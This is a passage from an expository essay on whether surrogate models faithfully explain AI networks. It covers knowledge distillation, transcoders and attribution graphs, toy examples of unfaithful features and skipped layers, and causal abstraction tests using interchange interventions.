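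The study is therefore only partly right that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why. When the right answer is held fixed, the models agree only moderately, and about equally, in their confidence and in which sentences matter. The agreement on sentences is still real, since shuffling the effects reduced r² to 0.175. Repeated measurements gave a noise ceiling of at least 0.91. Agreement was much lower for single words, with a median of 0.17.

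A close match in attention, an internal measurement, was even less informative here than a match in outputs. Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, gave answers that matched the other models' poorly, yet its attention was much like that of larger related models. A model can attend to a sentence without that sentence changing its answer, so similar attention doesn't imply similar reasons.

A surrogate with moderate average fidelity can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time. Picking at random would be right 29 per cent of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would be right 63 per cent of the time. On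 the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not predict when its choice of sentence would be right.

The study covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and it leaves out model families that provide no probabilities, such as Claude and GPT-5. It also did not fit its surrogates to their targets, and fitted ones might do better.

A surrogate may not need to match its target's answers to help explain where a behaviour came from. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large language models on the same ten collections of text. The collections that gave the large models low errors on a test generally did the same for models trained with 175 times less computation. This pattern held on two tests even when the small models answered no better than chance, but it was weaker for the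 very smallest models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. A small model can therefore help to predict how a change in training data will affect a large model, even if it is useless for predicting the large model's answers.

### Learning from a surrogate's failures

A surrogate that doesn't match its target can reveal something a good match would hide. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) studied networks that read a string one character at a time, update a hidden state, and accept or reject the string. They tried to replace each network with a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states.

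They used Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be answered by running the network on it. The second is whether the current automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. The second kind is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

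Weiss and colleagues answered the second question approximately, using another simplified model of the network that grouped similar hidden states together, starting with a single group. They explored this model and the automaton side by side. Wherever the two conflicted, they ran the relevant strings through the network itself. They gave L* a string as a counterexample only if the automaton and the network differed on it. If the grouping was wrong instead, they split a group and started again.

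The method recovered the right automaton for each of seven simple languages that researchers often use as benchmarks, taking under two seconds per language. Weiss and colleagues then tried it on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign.

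The automaton failed as a surrogate. After almost three minutes it had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. If so, the failure is useful evidence that the network had not learned the short rule it was supposed to learn.

One disagreement between the network and the automaton can be more informative than many agreements. The network had given 42,000 correct answers, but one wrong answer was enough to show that it hadn't learned what an email address is. Someone who knows the intended rule still has to decide whether the network or the automaton is wrong. Of the seven counterexamples the method found for this network, three were the network's mistakes and four were the automaton's.

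Disagreements are also hard to find by chance. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples for the email network beyond one that the researchers had supplied. In another test, networks learned to recognise strings with balanced brackets. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so each counterexample typically added one level of nesting to the automaton L* built. The new method reached eight levels, while random sampling reached two or three. The new method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings. It did well partly because it used the networks' hidden states, whose equivalent in a brain neuroscientists can seldom record in full.

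### Students that match their teachers' accuracy

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70 per cent chance of showing a fox, 25 per cent a dog and 5 per cent a cat, the student trains on all three numbers instead of just the label "fox". Engineers mostly use distillation to make smaller models, but a student is also a global surrogate of its teacher. The student can have the same architecture as the teacher, and then a perfect surrogate exists, because the student could have the same weights too.

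*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student's top answer matched its teacher's. With a small network that reads handwritten digits and plenty of examples, the two agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. With a larger network, ResNet-56, on photographs from 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80 per cent even when the student had the same architecture and many extra images. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly.

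When the teacher was a group of five networks, the highest agreement between student and teacher was 86 per cent. Students that had learned from a different teacher often agreed with the group nearly as much. This is again the problem of shared right answers, since two models that are right 75 and 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 70 per cent of questions, even if neither learned from the other.

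Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor match. The first was identifiability, meaning that the student might match the teacher on the training images but not elsewhere. More varied images helped only slightly, however. The second was that training fails to find a good match even on the training images, and the evidence favoured this explanation. With heavily altered images, students agreed with their teachers on as little as 60 per cent of the images they were training on.

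In a simpler experiment, the researchers started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. After training, the student matched the teacher poorly if a quarter or less of the mixture came from the teacher, but reached nearly 100 per cent agreement if three-eighths did. The uniqueness theorems describe what follows from a perfect match, but here ordinary training failed to find one, although the researchers knew it existed.

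*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of training data and found that the students that gained most from distillation also had the largest rise in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100 per cent. In image networks, distillation also made the students' internal features more like the teacher's, even though the students saw only its outputs. In language models, distilled students' features were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained without a teacher. Training a student to match a teacher's outputs can therefore make their internal features more alike, but does not reliably do so.

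Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On most reasoning tests, a student's agreement with its teacher had little relation to its accuracy, and on two arithmetic tests the more accurate students tended to agree with their teachers less. Accurate students didn't necessarily write out the same reasoning as their teachers either. They measured this by overlap in wording, which is only a rough guide to whether two arguments take the same steps. Written steps also may not reflect a network's internal computation.

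Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared right answers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied networks that classify sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Distillation cut the average difference between the students' and teachers' probabilities by more than half. Where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation moved its predictions towards the teacher's errors. Two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions because both learned from the same teacher. This shows how easily premise 1 can hold for AI networks, because fitting different systems to the same outputs makes them behave alike without giving them the same design.

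Researchers can compare the internals of a student and its teacher to see whether the student copied the mechanism as well as the behaviour. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) found that students reorganise, compress and discard their teachers' components, often relying more heavily on the few that remain. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2, an early 12-layer language model, with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced the teacher's mechanism.

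In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". GPT-2, the teacher, preferred the right name 94.8 per cent of the time and the student 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. None of the student's attention heads picked out the right name as some of the teacher's heads do. In the other task, the model completes a span of years with a year later than the first. The student was right 87.3 per cent of the time and the teacher 94.0 per cent, and a head in the student's layer 4 behaved much like the teacher's comparison head in layer 9.

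In the first result, the student lost ability as well as the mechanism and was a worse language model overall, so the two networks were not producing equal behaviour in different ways. In the second result, the student may have kept a head it started with rather than recovered the mechanism by matching outputs. It began training with copies of every second layer of the teacher, and the two similar heads have the same number within their layers.

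To transfer a mechanism more directly, *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained students to imitate selected internal components of the teacher as well as its outputs. These students performed better than students trained on outputs alone, and their internal mechanisms were aligned with the teacher's. Premise 2 doesn't apply to them, because their training also rewarded matching the teacher's internal components.

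## Surrogates of an AI network's internal components

Someone who has a network's weights can fit a surrogate to each layer instead of one to the whole network, because she can record exactly what goes into each layer and what comes out. Surrogates that have to match every layer have less freedom to use a different mechanism from the network's than one that has to match only the final answers. But she still fits each surrogate to inputs and outputs, so it can still predict a layer's output by steps the layer doesn't use.

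### Transcoders

Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that later layers take as input. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

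Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to stand in for MLPs. A transcoder has many more hidden units than the MLP it imitates, but only a few are active at once. Researchers call these units features. For an MLP input x, the transcoder computes:

features: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

prediction: Dz + c

E is the encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and D is the decoder, which determines what each active feature adds to the output. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise:

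loss = (squared distance between prediction and MLP output) + λ × (sum of feature activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. Suppose the MLP's output is (3, 1) and λ is 0.1. A transcoder that reproduces this output exactly with activations of 3, 2 and 1 has a loss of 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. A transcoder that predicts (3, 0.5) with a single activation of 3 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, so minimizing the loss selects the sparser transcoder even though it is less accurate.

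A transcoder is an encoding model of an MLP layer. Its features are φ(x), its decoder is the linear readout w, and it predicts the values in the MLP's output instead of the activity of recorded neurons. As with the mouse twin, training fits the features and the readout together. Premise 2 applies almost literally, since neither term of the loss compares the transcoder's hidden units with the MLP's. The sparsity penalty is meant to make the features readable. In a blind test of 50 randomly chosen features, Dunefsky and colleagues found that 41 each had a recognisable pattern in what activated them.

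Transcoders also make it easy to calculate how features in different layers affect each other. At a single position in the text, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is:

earlier feature's activation × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

If the activation is 2, the decoder vector is (1, 0.5) and the encoder vector is (0.4, 0.2), the dot product of the two vectors is 0.5 and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Only the activation depends on the text. The dot product is the same for every input, so it describes a general connection.

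### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all of a network's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

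To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original network, and they add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Its edges are the contributions from one node to another. A full graph can have millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output and group similar features by hand.

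For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote a D, an A or a G in the right place, and these paths converge on features that promote "DAG".

Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, a graph doesn't explain why the network attended where it did. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model selected B as the correct option.

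More generally, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph explains the substitute model, and that it explains the original only if the substitute is faithful.

### How well the replacement matches

The largest replacement model of the 18-layer network chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the set fairly hard by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. A replacement model in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) matched a 0.6-billion-parameter original on 98.7 per cent of tokens, but the prompts were narrow in range.

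Errors can build up when transcoders replace many layers at once. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier worked almost normally when transcoders replaced only its late MLPs, but performed worse when they replaced MLPs throughout the network. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator with transcoders in place of all 32 MLPs still produced the right composition but got textures, small objects and sharp edges wrong.

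The local replacement model, by contrast, matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for, because the researchers add its errors back in. A match guaranteed in this way can't be evidence about the mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs with interventions. Their hypotheses came from the graphs, whereas work on causal abstraction usually starts from a specified task or hypothesis.

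In one test, researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features in the original network. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. Some of this agreement is almost automatic because, with attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the same linear calculation in the graph and in the experiment. The test is informative because it also checks whether the indirect effects match.

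One of their examples is Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. In the graph, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column, which fits the graph well. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

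Such experiments are partly independent of the transcoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes another experiment, in which researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from the transcoder, but the original network produced the answer, so a badly wrong account of the network's computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

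A more demanding test made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original, then compared all the resulting changes. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often, but their responses to these changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Choosing the best predictor would therefore not have selected the most faithful model, as was also the case for the models of the mouse cortex tested with light.

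### A feature the target lacks

These discrepancies might come only from imprecise fitting. But Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which training leads a transcoder to learn a mechanism that the target doesn't have. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the first term is 0 and the second is 3. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, most of which contained many zeros, and it recovered this solution almost exactly. For each number in the input, it learned one feature for positive values and another for negative values.

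He then made about 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once. A simple feature of this kind is:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), added to each of the first three outputs

For the repeated input, the sum is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the first three outputs are all 1, which is correct. If two of the three numbers are 1 and the third is 0, the feature's activation is 0. The transcoder's ordinary features for these three numbers had also changed so that they no longer responded to the repeated input.

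The sparsity penalty explains why the transcoder memorises the repeated input. The target's own method needs three active features for that input, but one memorised feature can replace all three. Memorisation requires both repetition and the penalty, and Olah found that its amount depended on the product of the two. The target processes this input like any other, so the transcoder had memorised something that the target had not.

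The memorised feature gives the right answer for the repeated input but the wrong response to a small change. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the target's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. If only the memorised feature is active, the transcoder's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The Jacobians, which tabulate these sensitivities, differ accordingly:

| | Target: x₁ | Target: x₂ | Target: x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | Transcoder: x₂ | Transcoder: x₃ |
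|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the simulated zebrafish, researchers used the Jacobian to test models after training. Olah used it during training, by adding a penalty for the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the target's. In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing every entry would take too much computation for a large layer, but comparing how the transcoder and the target respond to small changes in random directions gives the same penalty on average. With Jacobian matching, the memorised feature disappeared, although some of the ordinary features were still slightly inaccurate.

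A transcoder trained this way no longer fits premise 2, because it is also trained to respond to small input changes as the target does. But it could exploit this objective by learning barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian while hardly affecting the output. Olah also doubts that a perfect Jacobian match is desirable in real language models. Such a model may spread one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. The layer's Jacobian then includes the side effects of sharing those neurons, which a good explanation might leave out.

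### Two steps turned into one

A transcoder can also omit a step that the target performs. Researchers built a two-layer network to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer computes:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1. Otherwise both are 0, so e + f shows whether a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer computes the answer:

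i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only when both pairs differ. The network needs both steps because without e, f, g and h the second layer would have no input.

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce all of these values in one step, using a lookup table. Write the four inputs as a list x. For each of the 12 input patterns p in which at least one pair differs, create the feature:

ReLU(p · x − 3)

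If x is the pattern p, the dot product is 4 and the feature's activation is 1. For any other pattern, the dot product is at most 2 and its activation is 0. Each feature can then write the correct values of e, f, g and h to the first layer's output and the correct value of i to the second's. The other four patterns need no feature, because e, f, g, h and i are all 0 for them. The features reconstruct both layers perfectly for all 16 inputs, but i no longer depends on e, f, g and h.

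The table compares the number of active features in this lookup table with the number in a transcoder that copies the network's own neurons:

| Input | Number of inputs | Active features, faithful copy | Active features, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The two have the same reconstruction error, so a penalty on active features favours the lookup table.

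The cross-layer transcoder that the researchers trained was more compact, with eight features in the first layer and none in the second, and it reconstructed both layers perfectly. Four features each responded to one of the inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one read only e, f, g and h, as the target does. The cross-layer transcoder therefore left out connections that exist in the target, a different error from that of the best predictor of the simulated zebrafish, which had recurrent connections that the simulation lacked.

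Anthropic's sparsity penalty also increases little when a feature writes to extra layers. It depends on the feature's activation multiplied by the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If a feature with an activation of 1 writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2, compared with a total of 4 for four separate features that each write to one layer. The penalty then applies tanh, which levels off as its input grows. If the scaling constants are 1, the penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96 for the single feature and 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 for the four separate ones.

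Ameisen and colleagues let features write to several layers because networks often strengthen the same information over many layers, which makes graphs long and repetitive. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one did not show. The researchers acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the original network, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

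### What the lookup table shows

After the researchers posted the XOR example online, a commenter suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, because a surrogate's faithfulness affects how well it generalises. The lookup table above would fail this test. If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 0, the target still outputs e = 1, but no feature in the table activates.

One of the researchers welcomed the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than generalisation. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The commenter answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Another commenter asked why the missing step matters, since a single layer can compute the whole function. The researcher answered that a transcoder is supposed to show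 how this particular network solves the task, and this network uses two steps.

As with premise 3, the disagreement is about what a surrogate is for. But a surrogate with the wrong mechanism can mispredict the effects of interventions even if it predicts the right output for every input, which matters to anyone who wants to use an attribution graph to edit a network. Suppose both pairs differ and someone sets e, f, g and h to zero. The target's answer changes from 1 to 0, while the lookup table's stays at 1.

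Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so it is harder to tell how often cross-layer transcoders skip steps there. The same researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When each layer had its own transcoder, the numbers were similar across layers. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers, while in graphs from separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. But different groups had trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so other differences in training may have contributed.

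Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a similar imbalance in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their transcoder had a fixed total number of active features per token and could distribute them freely across 36 layers. On average, it used 13.8 in the third layer, although that layer was easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last. The imbalance is consistent with early features performing computations that the model does in later steps. But it would also appear if early features only replaced repeated copies of the same information, which is what cross-layer transcoders are designed to do.

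The most specific evidence comes from how Gemma 2 completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. They were also active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and connected the answer mostly to features in the first layers. A researcher would conclude from the first graph that general grammar helps the model recite the licence, and from the second that the model has simply memorised the words. The interventions favour the first explanation, but the researchers accept that the second could be right.

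Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited a task in which GPT-2 completes a span of years, such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Using a cross-layer transcoder, Goodfire found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. But some features looked more like entries in a lookup table than the known neurons do, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 1711. Goodfire had selected its features using that one prompt, which may partly explain why some were so narrow.

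### Simplified attention and unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate made by simplifying the target itself can still fail on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

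It does this in its second attention layer, which computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each position it can attend to. The layer attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues recorded keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences and found the directions that captured most of their variation. They then kept only the strongest of these directions and left the rest of the network unchanged.

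The simplified network, with just four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification had the opposite fault. The original network spreads its attention over several positions, and the researchers simplified it to attend only to the best match. The simplified network matched the original closely even on new arrangements of brackets. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, however, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. A simplified network that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not match it on another.

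The researchers' analysis suggests that the first simplification failed because it discarded fine distinctions that the network needed for new sequences. The strongest directions captured coarser information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was often enough for familiar sequences. The finer distinctions accounted for less of the variation, so the simplification left them out. A transcoder that minimises average reconstruction error could have the same weakness, because modelling something small or rare barely reduces that error, even if the network sometimes depends on it.

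Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java programs. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages, particularly when the task was to copy a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head that appeared to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in other languages. The gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real programs contain other clues about which bracket comes next.

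### Does matching every layer help?

Anthropic's researchers argue that a transcoder can't differ much from the target's mechanism, because it has to match the output of every layer, not just the final answer. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Two algorithms may produce the same sorted list, but if their memory contents must also match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

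For example, these are the lists that insertion sort and merge sort hold after each step when they start from 4, 3, 2, 1:

| | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Step 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Step 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The lists after step 2 are enough to tell the two algorithms apart.

This is a good defence of transcoders that must predict each layer's output from that layer's own input. Such a transcoder can still use the wrong method within a layer, as in Olah's example, but it can't easily skip a layer. The defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can predict a late layer's output from features computed much earlier. The XOR transcoder matched both layers exactly on every input and still skipped a step. Ameisen and colleagues say that matching each layer should reduce the problem but doesn't guarantee faithfulness.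 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

Ground-truth tests partly support the defence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from the output itself. The vectors that the transcoders' features added to the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoders. Learning how a layer turns inputs into outputs therefore revealed more of its mechanism than learning to reproduce its outputs. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the recovery was far from exact.

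*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for real language models and found that many features were close copies of single MLP neurons. In late layers, these copies often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copied neurons alone gave the same figure, while the remaining features gave about 0.05.

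The remaining features were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. Some of the remaining features may be useful, because they respond to specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picks out. But the researchers are unsure whether the original network represents these phrases as separate features.

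They also built a replacement model from the most active neurons in each layer, with a small learned correction. It reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, yet its final predictions were closer to the original network's. So some of what transcoders learn in order to reduce reconstruction error seems to make little difference to the network's behaviour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary evidence about cross-layer transcoders. In two of them, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble the MLP's neurons less, which suggests that the connections across layers may not be faithful. But a feature could also differ from every individual neuron because it represents a real combination of several.

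Zhuo and colleagues improved both the reconstruction and the attribution graphs of cross-layer transcoders by letting the number of active features vary between layers. With the same total number of active features, the unexplained variance fell from 27.6 to 27.1 per cent. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output passes only through features and not through errors, rose from 0.577 to 0.617. The higher score means that the graphs are more complete, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful, because a lookup table with no reconstruction error would have a perfect replacement score.

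Other proposals change how transcoders are trained. The XOR example came with two suggestions: penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or limiting how many layers it can reach. A commenter who had tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were distributed across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started each feature's encoder close to the direction of a real neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron from 11 to 92 per cent, and training reached the same loss faster. Some of that resemblance is left over from the starting point, since many features barely move during training. They also measured faithfulness only through the Jacobian, so they have yet to show that these transcoders better predict the effects of larger interventions.

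## What full access to an AI network changes

Researchers could detect transcoders memorising inputs and skipping steps because they could look inside the networks that the transcoders imitated. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what the sciences of the mind would look like if researchers could record a brain in any detail and change its activity with unlimited precision. They point out that researchers often have such access to artificial networks, limited only by computing power. Premise 4, which extends the argument from brains to trained AI networks, depends on how much difference this access makes.

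### Neuroscience's obstacles, one at a time

Noise is the easiest obstacle to remove. Someone with a network's weights can make its calculations repeatable, so any mismatch with a surrogate is the surrogate's error. A user who sees only sampled text through an interface still has to deal with noise. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7, an estimate of that probability from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.046, and halving that error takes 400 samples. Most of this sampling is unnecessary if the interface also reports probabilities.

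Full access makes a still bigger difference to how many units can be recorded. Even the MICrONS recordings covered only about one in a thousand of the neurons in a mouse's brain, whereas the owner of an AI network can record every unit on every input. The interface user can't record any units, so she knows less about the network's internals than a neuroscientist with one electrode knows about a brain's.

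Access to the weights eases the shortage of stimuli but doesn't end it. The owner can run millions of inputs, whereas an animal in an experiment gets tired. However, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens, so she can test only a tiny share of them. People may later send the model prompts very different from the ones she tested. Someone with access only through an interface has the same problem and usually pays for every query.

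The network's owner can read every connection and its strength from the weights, without having to infer them from outputs. A user with access only to the interface may not even know how many layers the network has.

With full access to an AI network, researchers can silence its units with a few lines of code and another run, without the preparation that optogenetics requires. A user who reaches the network through an interface can change only the input, as Chlenski and colleagues did when they deleted sentences. Even with full access, there are far too many possible interventions to try them all. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, reports that fully understanding a network's circuits can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every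 possible combination of only 50 units would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second.

Interventions that are easy to run can still be hard to interpret, because their effects depend on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the part that the researcher changed. Neuroscientists already know this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region immediately disrupted singing, although birds with permanent damage to the region recovered their song. Similarly, when researchers switch off attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

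Premise 4 therefore holds for the interface user, who is in most respects worse off than a neuroscientist. It holds for the owner only as long as she judges a surrogate by its outputs. She can learn no more about the mechanism from a good match than a neuroscientist could, but she can go on to collect much better evidence.

### Testing a simpler description

In one sense, someone with full access to a network already has its mechanism, since the weights and code specify every step. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual problem of unobserved causes doesn't arise. But the weights and code are no easier to understand than an exact copy of the network would be. The difficulty is to find a simpler description that is still true of the network, one that captures its regularities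 and leaves out irrelevant detail.

Their test uses causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network. For example, suppose a network receives three numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A researcher suspects that it adds x and y first, stores the result at a location L, and then adds z. She can test this in four steps:

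1. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6.
2. She runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at L, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. She runs it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the activity at L with the activity she recorded.
4. She checks whether the output is now 9 + 3 = 12, as the simple algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. An output of 12 supports her hypothesis but doesn't yet show which two numbers the network added. Each number in the second run is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so swapping the sum of any two would give 12. Taking the activity from a run on (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish them:

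| What the network uses L for | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

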